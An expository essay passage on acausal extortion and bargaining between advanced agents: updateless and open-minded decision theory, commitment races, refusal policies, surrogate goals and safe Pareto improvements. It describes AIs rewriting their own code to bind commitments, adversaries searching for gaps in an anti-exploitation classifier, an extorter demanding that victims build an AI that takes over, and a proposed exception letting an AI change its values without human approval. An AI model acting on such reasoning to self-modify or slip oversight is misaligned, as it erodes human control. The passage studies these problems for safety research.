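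An honest agent may be unable to give a single value for *q*. In *Can free evidence be bad?*, Bradley and Steele show that Good's theorem does not extend to agents with imprecise beliefs under the plausible existing theories of how such agents should decide. So an agent that can only place *q* between 0.01 and 0.2 may sometimes have reason to avoid free evidence, even when nobody else is involved.

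The argument about shortened lists is more robust, because it works for any fixed way of scoring whole policies. Bob could score each policy by its worst average over that range, and removing policies from the list still could not improve the best score. But under this cautious standard he would pay, because refusing scores −$2,000 at worst and paying scores −$1,000. He would therefore be easier to extort than someone confident that *q* is small.

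### Threats that arrive by computation

One of Soto's commenters suggests that an agent be updateless about observations but update freely on the results of its own calculations. An agent that learns how a coin landed would stick to the policy it would have chosen beforehand, but if it proved a theorem, it would use the result. The commenter likes this proposal because it never discourages clear thinking, and accepts that the agent will lose some value in unusual cases.

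Soto doubts that anyone can draw a sharp line between calculation and observation. He adds that even if all advanced agents drew it in the same place, some might still exploit others for updating on calculations. The commenter thought an agent could protect itself in those situations with a precommitment mechanism. Soto replies that the agent would have to choose the precommitment before it had thought much about anything, so it might choose badly.

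An agent that is updateless about observations but not about the results of calculations could refuse to pay when Alice sends a letter, because the letter is an observation. But the target of a purely acausal threat learns of it through calculation. The agent would take the result as settled and ask what to do now that the extorter has bound itself, which is how Bob reasons when he pays. It could therefore resist ordinary blackmail and still need deliberate ignorance against distant extorters.

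### Chicken with a predictor who may be crazy

Macé and colleagues study agents whose priors leave out a relevant possibility. Awareness growth happens when such an agent conceives of the missing possibility. Ordinary probabilistic learning cannot handle this, because it only moves probability among possibilities the agent had already considered.

One example is a game of Chicken between a driver and a predictor who knows exactly what she will do. The predictor moves first, and the driver sees his move before making her own. She gets 0 if she dares and he swerves, −1 if she swerves and he dares, and −10 if both dare and crash.

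Once the predictor has dared, the driver does better by swerving than by crashing. But if her policy is to swerve when he dares, he predicts this and dares, so she gets −1, whereas if her policy is to dare whatever he does, he swerves and she gets 0. An updateless driver therefore always dares. The predictor's dare works like a threat, and swerving is compliance.

Macé and colleagues then add a "crazy" predictor, who dares whatever her policy is. He might enjoy crashes or dare by mistake. They think a more realistic version would be a bargainer who has committed himself because of an idea of fairness that the other side never considered. Let *p* be the prior probability that the predictor is crazy. Always daring now gives the driver 0 against a normal predictor and −10 against a crazy one, for an average of −10*p*. Swerving when he dares gives her −1 against both. She should therefore swerve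 if *p* is greater than 1/10, the same threshold as Bob's, because a crash is again ten times as bad as giving way.

The updateless driver uses the prior value of *p* even after she has seen him dare. Suppose *p* is 0.05, so always daring is worth −0.5 and is her best policy. If he dares, she can infer that he is crazy, because a normal predictor would have swerved. A driver who updated on this would swerve and save herself 9 units. The updateless driver crashes, because she keeps to the policy that gets her her way in the other 95 per cent of cases.

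Now suppose she has never thought of a crazy predictor. She plans to dare every time and expects him to swerve. He dares instead, and she thinks of the crazy type only afterward.

A closed-minded driver ignores the discovery and keeps daring, while an open-minded driver asks what prior she should have had if she had thought of crazy predictors at the start. She then follows the policy that looks best under that prior, as long as it fits what she has already done. If she gives the two types equal probability, which Macé and colleagues offer only as an unrealistic illustration, she swerves. If she decides that *p* should have been 0.05, she keeps daring.

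| Driver's response to the discovery | Normal predictor | Crazy predictor | Average if *p* = 0.05 | Average if *p* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps daring | 0 | −10 | −0.5 | −5 |
| Swerves | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

A normal predictor can exploit an open-minded driver. If he foresees that she will settle on *p* = 0.5, he dares in order to make her think of crazy predictors. She swerves and gets −1, where a closed-minded driver would have got 0. Macé and colleagues consider a rule that prevents this by having the agent keep its old policy whenever revising it would make the agent exploitable. But a driver who follows the rule crashes into the crazy predictors she now believes are common. Macé and colleagues show that no approach can always be both unexploitable and optimal by the revised prior, and they prefer optimality.

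### When an ignorant agent finds out

Even a careful agent might stumble on a demand while thinking about something else. The worst response is to consider the threat in isolation and comply whenever the chance of punishment is high enough, since this makes extortion profitable.

A closed-minded agent carries on as if nothing had happened, which amounts to refusal. This is simple, but an agent that relied on ignorance because it could not trust itself to refuse may be unable to do it. Macé and colleagues add that a closed-minded plan is not always well defined, because the agent may discover, for instance, that an action in the plan is impossible.

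An open-minded agent would ask what policy it should have adopted if it had thought of this extorter at the start. With the driver's payoffs, it should refuse unless more than a tenth of such extorters would carry out the threat whatever they predicted. It should not raise its estimate of that fraction because it has now worked out the threat, just as the driver should not raise *p* because she has seen the predictor dare.

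An agent that has just thought of something terrible is badly placed to judge how common it is, and if it divides its belief equally between two kinds of extorter, it will comply. But an agent that deliberately chose ignorance already knew that extorters were possible and lacked only the particular demand, so it could have decided in advance to refuse any demand it discovered. An AI whose designers kept the whole subject out of its thinking has no such plan unless they also gave it one.

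Kokotajlo doubted that open-mindedness helps much with threats. An extorter could reason that the target will not update on the threat but will become aware of it and then give in. One of the three replied that the open-minded target is no worse off, because a target with the same prior and full awareness from the start would also have wanted to give in. On this view, the advantage of open-mindedness is that an agent can keep thinking without being stuck with commitments it made in ignorance.

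This reply is right, provided the revised prior is sensible. Kokotajlo's extorter benefits when the target overestimates how many extorters are like the crazy predictor, and agents could commit to outlandish threats to encourage that mistake.

The predictor makes the driver aware by daring in front of her, but a distant extorter cannot do anything similar. Ignorance therefore blocks the first step of this kind of exploitation. This helps an open-minded agent whose revised prior would make it too ready to comply, but does little for one that would still refuse after revising its prior.

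Soto maintains that open-mindedness leaves the basic trade-off in place and only explores which partial commitments look safest. A defender of open-mindedness argues that an open-minded agent can have reason, by its own standards, to stop being open-minded if it knows of a specific way that others could punish it for continuing and takes the danger seriously enough. If it knows of no such way, the defender adds, assuming that harm will follow would be arbitrary. So a target that expected extorters to exploit its next discovery could close its mind beforehand and commit to refusal. One reason this might work, Macé and colleagues suggest, is that other agents may find a closed-minded policy easier to simulate and so easier to rely on.

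### Extorters already in the prior

Abram Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) argues for a broader form of open-mindedness in updateless decision theory (UDT). Demski imagines the predictor from the coin bet returning every week to ask for another $100 because of the same toss. Had the coin landed the other way, the predictor would have paid $10,000 in every week that the agent would have given up the $100. The calculation is the same each week, so an updateless agent pays forever. Demski suspects that by the hundredth week many readers would feel foolish for giving up so much to benefit a world that never existed.

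In Demski's other example, an agent on Earth starts with a prior that gives even odds to living in Lizard World, where the lizards greatly reward anyone whose policy is to update in the ordinary way. If the reward is large enough, an updateless agent on Earth will refuse the coin bet because of it, even though the agent will never meet the lizards. Demski argues that agents need broad priors to learn about the world, and that broad priors include many worlds like Lizard World.

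If the lizards punish disobedience instead of rewarding obedience, they become extorters. An ideal updateless agent with a broad prior takes them into account when it first chooses its policy, without having to discover them, so refusing to model them later doesn't protect it. For ignorance to protect this agent, its designers would have to leave such extorters out of its prior or give them almost no weight.

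Demski considers several ways to limit their influence. One is to keep the updateless rule but apply it from a prior that gradually absorbs the agent's observations after a delay. The agent would eventually stop paying for the old coin toss, and it would stop worrying about Lizard World once its prior had absorbed the fact that it lives on Earth. Demski uses the idea to show that a strictly updateless agent can refuse to learn in a way that seems bad, though he does not insist that every rational agent must learn like this.

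Gradual learning helps less against distant extorters. Evidence from Earth can rule out living in Lizard World, but not the existence of a hostile AI in a far galaxy. Learning can also weaken a refusal policy. Bob refuses Alice partly because of all the cases in which a known refuser is never threatened. If she can hurt him every week, and he slowly updates on the fact that her threat is real, he will eventually stop giving weight to those cases and give in. Ignorance would then have some value again, because it would keep him from updating on the threat.

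Demski also imagines the hypotheses in a prior bargaining with one another, so that a "greedy" hypothesis, one that demands too much from the rest, loses influence. He leaves open whether such bargaining could justify mostly ignoring Lizard World. If it could, an agent might discount extorters without being ignorant of them.

The main objection Demski considers is that an agent that updates at all has a reason to rewrite itself so that it doesn't. He answers with a thought experiment in which designers want an AI to use humanity's prior but have only narrowed it down to two candidates. They would want the AI to find out which is correct and use that one, rather than act on a mixture of the two forever. He thinks people are in a similar position, since they are still working out which prior to endorse. In the comments on his post, one of the originators of open-mindedness says they also meant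 it to cover changes of prior that come from reflecting on how to set one.

Demski said in 2024 that he knew of no theorem showing that updateless agents would avoid rewriting themselves. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) has since sketched basic results on when agents that maximise expected utility, including several versions of updateless decision theory, keep their properties over time. Earlier work on agents that must prove their actions meet some standard had run into serious obstacles from a theorem in logic. Self-modification matters for extortion because a refusal policy protects an agent only while the agent keeps the decision procedure behind it, and an extorter that looks far enough ahead will account for any expected change.

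## Can an agent commit first and model others afterwards?

An ideal updateless agent chooses its whole policy at once. Real agents need time to think, and while they think they may work out what other agents will do. They therefore seem to have a reason to postpone modelling extorters until they have made their commitments. But good commitments take thought, and the longer an agent thinks, the more likely it is to learn about an extorter before it is ready to commit.

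### Logical time

Decision theorists on LessWrong use "logical time" as an informal term for the order in which agents work things out by reasoning. If a chess player imagines moving her bishop, sees that she would lose, and leaves it alone, her real move comes later in logical time than the imagined game because it depends on how that game turned out. Similarly, an extorter that committed itself a billion years ago still comes later in logical time than its target if it first worked out what the target would do.

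An agent that predicts another places itself later in logical time. This usually helps, since the predictor can adapt to what it foresees. In Chicken it hurts, because the driver who adapts is the one who swerves. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) discusses a game by Vladimir Slepnev with the same feature. A human and an AI each write down a number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars it wrote down, and otherwise neither receives anything. The human knows that the AI can simulate him, so he writes 9. The AI foresees this and writes 1, because any higher number would get it nothing. The human therefore gets $9 and the AI only $1, even though the AI is the better reasoner.

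### An agent that simulates its predictor

In Newcomb's problem, a predictor offers an agent two boxes. The first contains $1,000. The second contains $1,000,000 if the predictor expects the agent to take that box alone, and is empty if the predictor expects it to take both. When the prediction is right, an agent that takes only the second box gets $1,000,000 and an agent that takes both gets $1,000.

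*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* examines Agent Simulates Predictor, a variant of Newcomb's problem that it quotes from Gary Drescher. The agent has much more computing power than the predictor, so it can simulate the predictor to learn what is in the second box before choosing. If the box is full, taking both gets $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If it is empty, taking both gets $1,000 instead of nothing. The agent therefore takes both whatever it finds. The predictor is too weak to simulate the agent, but it can follow this short argument, so it leaves the box empty. The agent gets $1,000 and would have done better if it had been unable to look.

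Slepnev made the problem precise using two standard axiom systems, Peano arithmetic and the stronger set theory ZFC, which can prove that Peano arithmetic is sound. The agent looks for a proof that one of its actions yields $1,001,000. If it finds none, it looks for a proof of $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0. It takes the action in the first proof it finds.

In the version that goes well, the predictor searches every proof in Peano arithmetic, while the agent uses ZFC but only searches proofs up to a certain length. The agent can't retrace the predictor's whole search, but it can show that the predictor will expect it to take one box exactly when it does. It therefore has a short proof that taking one box yields $1,000,000, and it finds no proof of anything better.

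In the version that goes badly, the two sides swap methods. The agent can now retrace the predictor's search, so it treats the contents of the box as settled and takes both boxes. The predictor has the stronger axioms and proves beforehand that the agent will do this. A commenter pointed out that the agent is arguably right to take both boxes, because it doesn't know whether the predictor's axioms are consistent. The commenter still found it worrying that the agent proves that taking one box would leave it with nothing, and never proves that taking one box would earn it $1,000,000.

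A target that works out an extorter's commitment and then updates on it is in a similar position. The extorter needs only a rough idea of how such a target reasons to know that the target will give in.

### Choosing early

An agent can get the $1,000,000 if it settles how it will choose before it works out what the predictor does. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* proposes a method based on a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical claims and improves them as it computes for longer. An early stage of the inductor picks the policy. Its probabilities leave the predictor's action uncertain, so the agent can still treat the prediction as linked to its own choice. Later stages have more accurate probabilities, but the agent still follows the policy picked earlier.

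At the early stage, the agent is also ignorant of nearly everything else. An agent that is updateless only about a coin can write down a response to each way the coin might land, but one that is updateless about its own calculations has to hand control to later stages that understand more than it does, and it cannot list everything they might discover. *Embedded Agency* (2019) objects that updateless choice makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every situation, whereas a real agent must be able to think of new possibilities. Open-minded updatelessness is an attempt to solve this by letting the agent revise its prior. In the comments under *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Soto suspects that updateless agents may do worse on average in complex environments, because they get stuck with bad priors and fail to coordinate.

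An agent sometimes does better by modelling the other player. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023) describes a game in which one player can propose a joint project, propose a guessing game that heavily favours him, or decline to play. If the other player can never simulate him, he proposes the guessing game. If she can simulate him for free, he would lose 150 in the guessing game, and she would also use the simulation to betray him in the joint project, so he is better off not playing. An intermediate price works best. At 101, simulation is worth buying to guard against the guessing game but not to betray him. She still has to simulate him some of the time, since he would go back to the guessing game if she never did.

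### Why agents race to commit

Kokotajlo describes agents that choose purely by expected consequences as both bullies and cowards. They threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate, and they give in to credible threats. Concern for reputation often restrains them. For example, a child who expects to be bullied again if he hands over his lunch money has a reason to refuse. But when the stakes are high enough, or reputation matters too little, a commitment race begins, and each agent may commit to making a large demand or to refusing everyone else's demands.

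Kokotajlo thinks acausal bargaining increases the pressure to commit early. Becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once, so agents have an incentive to do it as soon as possible. Agents also can't bluff, because others are working out what they think and acting on it. He compares this to the centipede game, where two players take turns deciding whether to take the larger share of a growing pot or pass. Both would gain if they kept passing, but each wants to stop just before the other does. Similarly, agents in a commitment race would all gain from learning more before they committed, but each gains by committing a little sooner.

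Agents that rush to commit may make foolish commitments. As a toddler, a friend of Kokotajlo's used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. It would have gone badly if she had been able to bind herself to that. Kokotajlo resolved to be updateless when he first heard of the idea, and was later glad that he couldn't make the resolution permanent. An AI might be able to do so by altering its own code.

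Early commitments may also conflict with each other. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each think briefly about game theory and then bind themselves to punish bullies severely. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. When they meet years later, they go to war.

Two respectable standards of fairness can lead to very different divisions. In an invented example, two AIs must divide 100 units of a resource. The first values every unit equally, while the second has no use for more than 50. The Nash solution maximises the product of their gains, which gives each AI 50 units. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most it could have gained, so the first gets about 67 units (two-thirds of 100) and the second about 33 (two-thirds of 50). If the first AI has bound itself to accept no less than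 67 and the second no less than 50, their demands total 117 units, and each believes it is standing up to a bully.

Kokotajlo considered the objection that any AI rash enough to commit in this way would be harmless, because it would fall for so many other arguments for acting before it is too late. He hoped this was true but didn't want to rely on it. He made the whole argument tentatively in 2019, and by September 2020 he considered commitment races one of the most important things to think about.

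### Putting off thoughts about adversaries

In a later discussion, a participant who had devised two versions of updateless decision theory said they had thought about commitment races on and off since 2009 without much progress. Kokotajlo agreed that there may be no simple decision algorithm that handles them well, and suggested several tools that might help.

One of them is postponement. An agent that keeps reasoning may learn of a commitment made earlier in logical time by someone who predicted that it would learn of it and yield, but if it stops reasoning too soon, it may rewrite itself in some crazy way. Kokotajlo's compromise is for the agent to make a cautious change to itself early on, so that it puts off detailed thought about what adversaries might do but keeps reasoning about everything else. It lifts the restriction once it has studied commitment races and cooperation and adopted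 bargaining policies with good properties. He thought things might mostly work out if the agents in a race were smart enough to do this before they happened to learn too much about one another.

The proposal assumes the agent can study bargaining in general without studying any particular opponent. Human history offers a lot of suitable material. Kokotajlo notes that many cultures have had to deal with people who bind themselves by oaths, and have developed ideas of fairness that let people with different interests coordinate without rewarding exploiters.

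Another of Kokotajlo's tools is a near-absolute rule against being exploited. The agent checks each action it considers with a classifier that judges whether the action would amount to giving in to exploitation. An adversary, especially one that can simulate the agent in detail, might search for a kind of exploitation that the classifier misses. Kokotajlo suggested that the classifier could count the results of any such search as exploitation too. The agent could improve the classifier as it learned, as long as it applied the current version to its own reasoning about changes, so that nobody could persuade it to leave a gap.

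A commenter doubted that such a rule is robust. It protects the agent from exploiters who respond to incentives, but an exploiter may have committed early for the same reason as the agent, fearing that it would lose bargaining power if it waited. The exploiter might also decline to update on what it later learns about the agent. Each seems to assume that everyone else will adapt to its commitment.

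Kokotajlo replied that the rule doesn't assume this. Exploitation has to benefit the exploiter, so nobody can exploit a rock or an agent that never gives in to threats, though others may still hurt such an agent. An agent that cares only about consequences should therefore adopt the rule only if it expects to meet few agents already committed to hurting everyone who won't surrender. He admitted that the logic of commitment races doesn't guarantee that such agents will be rare.

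The commenter accepted the distinction and added that such an attacker need not be stupid, because it may have expected to gain from its commitment when it made it. Kokotajlo and the commenter both thought some asymmetries favour fair agents. The commenter guessed that only an agent with extreme values and little to lose would commit to pointless harm. Kokotajlo was hopeful overall, but not confident enough to consider the problem solved. His answer supports a refusal policy as a defence against being used, but leaves open how much harm an agent will suffer for adopting one. Modelling others later doesn't settle that question either, because the agent has to choose its policy before it knows which others have already committed.

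The participant with the updateless theories also worried that AIs may learn from humans how to handle threats, which humans often do badly. Governments negotiate with terrorists, and many people obey unsubstantiated threats of hell. Kokotajlo answered that most people would probably pay a ransom for someone they love, but kidnapping is rare because governments suppress it. This is not very reassuring about acausal threats, since no government could suppress extorters in a distant galaxy. The participant also feared that an acausal exploiter could demand far more than a human one, such as that its victims build an AI with the exploiter's values and let it take over.

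### Is it enough to commit before simulating?

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a forum post from April 2025, began as a much more confident defence of committing first. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) Its story resembles Arbital's, except that the target is a human civilisation that simulates the paperclip maximizer. The simulated AI warns the humans that a copy of it elsewhere will simulate them, and will torture them if they aren't making enough paperclips. They check its code, find that the threat is genuine and give in.

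The post's remedy is for the civilisation to make a binding commitment, before simulating anything, to refuse all threats and to inflict half as much harm on an aggressor as the aggressor inflicts on it. Retaliation is useful only if the civilisation controls something the aggressor values, but refusal alone would make the threat unprofitable.

The post originally said that an agent could take time to think carefully about what to commit to. The agent must commit before it simulates the others, and before it has used so much computation on its decision that they can no longer simulate it and read the commitment, but neither deadline seemed urgent to the author.

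Two careful agents could still make incompatible commitments. The post illustrates its answer with two agents dividing a pie. Each decides what share to claim without looking at the other's claim. If the claims add up to more than the whole pie, each agent punishes the other in proportion to the overlap.

Suppose both claim 51 per cent. Each is then willing to leave the other 49 per cent and destroys anything beyond that, so both start from 49. Each side also destroys half a point of the other's share for every point by which its own share falls short of 51. At 49 they are both 2 points short, so each destroys 1 point and they are left with 48. They are now 3 points short, which raises the penalty to 1.5 and leaves them with 47.5, and the next step leaves 47.25. The final share *x* satisfies

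*x* = 49 − 0.5(51 − *x*),

which gives *x* = 47. The two sides have lost 6 per cent of the pie between them and avoided a war.

The extra punishment for falling short discourages greed. If each side destroyed only what the other took above its allowance, a player facing a claim of 51 would end up with 49 whether he claimed 51 or 70. He might as well claim 70, in case he met someone who claimed only 30. The table shows the results of the full rule for some other claims.

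| Claims (per cent) | First side keeps | Second side keeps | Destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 and 51 | 49 | 51 | 0 |
| 51 and 51 | 47 | 47 | 6 |
| 60 and 60 | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| 70 and 51 | 28 | 9 | 63 |
| Two-thirds each | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Claiming 70 now leaves the greedy player with 28. But losses grow quickly even when both sides think they are being reasonable. If both claim the same share, each loses 3 points for every point that share is above 50. The two AIs with different ideas of fairness, who claimed about 67 and 50, would get about 33 and 17, losing half the resource. The rule works well only if the claims add up to about 100. The post predicts that superintelligences will guess each other's claims well enough for this, but doesn't prove it.

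### Two weaknesses

On 13 April 2025 the author added a note to the post saying they were less certain about the solution. It assumes each side can finish choosing its commitment without accidentally imagining the other accurately enough to be open to a threat. An agent could commit to ignoring whatever it imagined by accident, but it might not be wise enough to do so in time. The author still gave the solution a 75 per cent chance of working.

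This weakness matters a great deal for deliberate ignorance. The post assumed that acausal influence starts when one agent deliberately simulates another. If abstract reasoning can reveal a demand, as Critch's view of acausal dealings suggests, an agent may learn of one while still studying bargaining in general. The safest course is to start with a crude commitment to refuse any threat discovered along the way, then work out the details while that commitment is in force.

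Three days later the author described a second flaw as potentially fatal. It concerns agents like "a rock with an ultimatum", which have fixed demands and can't be bargained with. The post had dismissed them on the grounds that either they were as stupid as real rocks and had no power, or a smarter agent had made them and was the one to deal with. A commenter supported this by arguing that refusing a rock punishes the earlier decision to become one. If unfair agents often turned themselves into rocks to avoid punishment, others would learn to suspect every rock.

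The author then noticed that an agent could add an exception to its refusal policy and yield to a rock only if the rock had bound itself without foreseeing the exception. Yielding then saves the agent from punishment, and it shouldn't make rocks more common, since nobody becomes this kind of rock in response to the exception. On the author's own model, the exception therefore looks like an improvement. But if agents adopt it, becoming a rock may be a winning strategy for those who don't know that it is, and the race could start again.

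The exception is hard to apply safely, because the agent would have to find out why the rock had bound itself, and a clever extorter would try to look like a rock that had foreseen nothing. Suppose an agent loses 1 unit by yielding and 10 by being punished, and an agent that makes the exception meets an innocent rock in one of every hundred encounters. Yielding to that rock saves it 9 units, an average of 0.09 per encounter. If the exception also attracts disguised extorters in more than 9 of every hundred encounters, and the agent loses 1 unit to each, it loses more than it saves. An agent should therefore add the exception only if it can reliably detect the disguise.

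The author considered one way out. Even a complex mind may make its decisions using simple components, which a much simpler agent might be able to imagine. The complex mind's refusal could then discourage the simple agent from becoming a rock, even though the simple agent could never simulate the whole mind. The author wasn't sure that this was enough, and settled for the more modest claim that the solution could keep a small overlap between commitments from turning into a disaster. But avoiding simulation would no longer be an easy way to resist acausal influence.

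### What to settle before looking

An agent should commit to refusing threats before it models any particular extorter, and the commitment should cover threats it discovers by accident or sooner than it planned.

The agent also needs a way to tell threats from hard bargains. The AIs that disagreed over fairness went to war because both had resolved to resist bullying. An agent can reduce this danger by allowing for several reasonable standards of fairness, although a very tolerant agent encourages others to choose whichever standard favours them. The agent can wait longer to settle on an exact share than to commit to refusing threats, since it may learn more about fairness without learning what any adversary demands.

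Lastly, the agent has to decide what happens if its commitment clashes with one that another agent made in equal ignorance. Agents in contact could agree that commitments bind only after a waiting period, which would give them time to notice a clash. Distant agents can't make such an agreement. The commenter who questioned Kokotajlo's rule thought people should mostly leave the choice of bargaining strategy to smarter AIs, and make sure safeguards against a clash are in place before it is too late.

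### Making a clash less costly

The safeguards the commenter had in mind resemble safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave every party at least as well off, whatever strategies they started with. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (April 2026) describes how the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that tries to prevent conflict between powerful AIs, plans to study these improvements.

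The agenda describes two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of some resource. If neither can immediately verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand and then find themselves in conflict. Under the pie rule, each would get 20 per cent. Each could instead promise to withdraw its demand if the other's is incompatible, but an AI that expects its rival to exploit this promise will prefer not to make it. A safe Pareto improvement leaves both demands in place and makes the conflict less destructive.

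One way to do this is to agree on a milder fallback. Suppose one AI will demand half of the influence over a successor's values, and the other will demand 80 per cent and set off a doomsday device if refused. Each could add a clause saying that if the talks fail and the other side has added one too, both will try to take over without using doomsday devices. They could also simulate a war and honour the result. Neither AI lowers its demand or has to accept the other's idea of fairness.

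Surrogate goals are more relevant to extortion. An agent designs its successor to care about some new outcome slightly more than its original goals, so that extorters will threaten the new outcome instead. For example, an AI that cares about suffering might give its successor an equally strong dislike of anyone computing a certain string of meaningless digits. If the paperclip maximizer needs slightly less computing power to produce the digits than to simulate suffering minds, it will threaten to produce the digits instead. If the successor refuses, the extorter wastes computing power and nobody suffers.

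The extorter should lose almost as much by carrying out the threat to the surrogate goal as by carrying out the original threat. In the earlier model of the extorter's decision, with *g* = 10, *c* = 1 and *k* = 1, a target whose overall chance of complying was 0.16 was safe because the extorter expected to lose 0.24. If *c*, the extorter's loss from carrying out the threat, were 0.1 instead of 1, the extorter would expect to gain about 0.5, so the surrogate would attract extorters. If *c* were 0.9, the extorter would still expect a loss.

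A surrogate goal could reduce the harm from extorters that threaten everyone, which ignorance and refusal do not reduce. The target can adopt one without modelling any particular extorter, so it can still postpone that modelling. But the extorter must know about the surrogate goal, and its own commitment must allow it to change what it threatens. A distant extorter would have to predict the goal, and one that had already bound itself to creating suffering minds would still create them.

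The order of commitments also matters. An agent that chooses its demands knowing that a successor with a surrogate goal will receive the threats has less to lose and may bargain recklessly. Others can foresee this and refuse to cooperate. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore takes seriously the argument that surrogate goals work only if agents adopt them before making any other bargaining commitments. An agent that accepted this argument would adopt the surrogate goal first, then its refusal policy, and only then start to model extorters. This order is hard to reconcile with making a crude refusal commitment as early as possible, unless the agent had the surrogate goal from the beginning.

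The agenda considers two tests for whether an agent is bargaining more aggressively because it expects protection. Under the weaker test, the agent must make the same demand whether or not the other side joins the arrangement. Under the stronger test, it must make the demand it would have made if it had known from the start that the other side wouldn't join. An agent that always demands 60 per cent, but would have demanded only 50 if it had known the other side wouldn't join, passes the weaker test and fails the stronger one. The group hasn't decided whether the stronger test is necessary.

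It also remains unclear when agents would choose these arrangements. Even if everyone would gain from some safe Pareto improvement, they may each insist on a different one. DiGiovanni and colleagues proved in 2024 that, under certain assumptions, agents will settle on an improvement that leaves none of them worse off than if it had fully conceded to the others. The proof assumes that the agents commit independently, and that each can verify how the others' commitments would have responded to different commitments. It also makes assumptions about how agents expect non-participants to behave. Agents that postpone modelling each other can commit independently, but verification would be hard for agents in different galaxies.

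A commenter on the agenda expected smart agents to manage without any of this, since they could follow a policy that gives a fair split to anyone who responds sensibly to it and avoids destroying the whole pie when someone doesn't. DiGiovanni, who wrote the agenda, replied that an opponent may have committed earlier because it expected a different policy. That commitment may have been reasonable given what the opponent believed, even if it turns out badly for both sides.

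The Center on Long-Term Risk agrees that advanced AIs will probably use safe Pareto improvements without help, but worries that earlier systems or their developers will rule them out by mistake. For example, developers might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal. The group suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot consult any humans. In February 2026, it held a workshop on how AI companies could make safe Pareto improvements more likely. Outside participants stressed that the concepts still need clarifying, according to its *Summer Update 2026* (2026).

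## What does the agent lose in trade?

An agent that never models distant agents can neither give in to their threats nor accept their offers. Acausal trade requires much of the same reasoning as extortion, because each side must work out what the other wants and whether the other will reciprocate. The loss from ignorance therefore depends on how much trade the agent can do without thinking about particular partners, and on whether acausal trade is worth anything.

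### One trade, step by step

In *Acausal normalcy*, Critch imagines a human civilisation that values animal welfare and an alien one that values beautiful paperclips. Suppose the humans, by their own values, lose 2 units by giving up a planet to paperclips and gain 12 from a planet of happy animals in the aliens' region. If the same figures hold for the aliens, a swap makes each side 10 units better off.

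The humans first consider that other civilisations may exist and may want things humans could provide. This takes only the shallowest level of modelling, which is knowing that acausal trade is possible.

Next they work out that some civilisations want paperclips and could look after animals in return. The target of a threat infers a demand by the same kind of reasoning.

The humans then have to judge whether the aliens' choice depends on theirs. The two sides are in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Making paperclips is worthwhile for the humans only if it raises the chance that the aliens look after animals by more than one-sixth (2 divided by 12). To find out, they have to check the aliens' commitment, as a target checks whether an extorter means its threat.

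They might also simulate the aliens to settle details, such as how happy the animals have to be. The aliens go through the same steps, and both sides act without ever seeing what the other did.

An offer differs from a threat in what happens to an agent that declines. If the humans decline, aliens who only want to trade will keep their planet for themselves, whereas an extorter will do something worse. But the humans can't tell which they face until they work out what the aliens want and what the aliens would do if refused. So a rule against inferring demands blocks offers as well as threats.

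### Proofs instead of simulations

Critch's suggestion that the two sides rely on proofs instead of simulation comes from research on programs that play the Prisoner's Dilemma after reading each other's source code. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, describes three kinds of these programs. CliqueBot cooperates only with copies of itself. FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will. Simulation-based programs run the opponent's code and react to the result, but occasionally act without running it so that two of them don't simulate each other forever.

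Two FairBots cooperate because of Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, and Duclaux and colleagues have checked such proofs by machine. Critch prefers a simpler result called Payor's lemma. Let *x* mean "both sides cooperate" and □*x* mean "there is a proof of *x*". Each side resolves to cooperate if it can prove that a proof of cooperation would be enough to bring cooperation about. Together these resolutions give □(□*x* → *x*) → *x*, and the rest takes six lines:

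1. If *x* is true, then □*x* → *x* is true as well.
2. So if there is a proof of *x*, there is a proof of □*x* → *x*.
3. By the two sides' resolutions, a proof of □*x* → *x* makes *x* true.
4. Lines 2 and 3 together give □*x* → *x*.
5. Line 4 is now proved, so □(□*x* → *x*) holds.
6. By line 3, *x* is true, and both sides cooperate.

Neither side had to simulate the other. However, line 3 assumes that each side knows what the other has resolved. The programs learn this by reading code, but the humans can't read the code of a civilisation in another galaxy, so they would have to infer its resolution from general arguments about how such civilisations think. The reviewer of *Acausal normalcy* who doubted the proof-based model adds that nobody knows a natural way to extend it far beyond FairBots in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A commenter under the original post expects civilisations to run at least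 some simulations, since each method has diminishing returns and civilisations can combine several.

Proofs make a commitment easier to check, but the humans still have to check it and know that their partner wants paperclips, so an agent restricted to coarse modelling can't make this trade.

### Cooperation without a particular partner

A different kind of acausal cooperation, now called evidential cooperation in large worlds, requires much less knowledge. Oesterheld (2017) proposed it in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* and introduced it with a game adapted from the writer Douglas Hofstadter.

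Twenty people receive the same letter and can't communicate. Each can cooperate, which gives every other participant $2, or defect, which gives herself $5. Defecting earns a participant $5 more than cooperating, whatever the others do, but everyone gets $38 if all cooperate and $5 if all defect. The letter also says that the participants think alike about odd problems like this, so a participant who cooperates has evidence that the others will too. If her cooperating raises each of the other 19 participants' chance of cooperating by *d*, it is worth $38 × *d* to her and costs $5, so she should cooperate when *d* is above about 0.13.

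Oesterheld argues that agents in a very large universe are playing a similar game. He imagines an agent that cares only about reducing suffering and lives where little suffering remains. It can reduce suffering slightly further, which it values at 1 unit, or create a happy society full of art and science, which agents elsewhere with other values would value at 100 units. Somewhere else, an agent that cares about art has plenty of it but has neglected the suffering around it, which it could relieve with few resources. If the two agents think alike, then one being generous is evidence that the other will be too.

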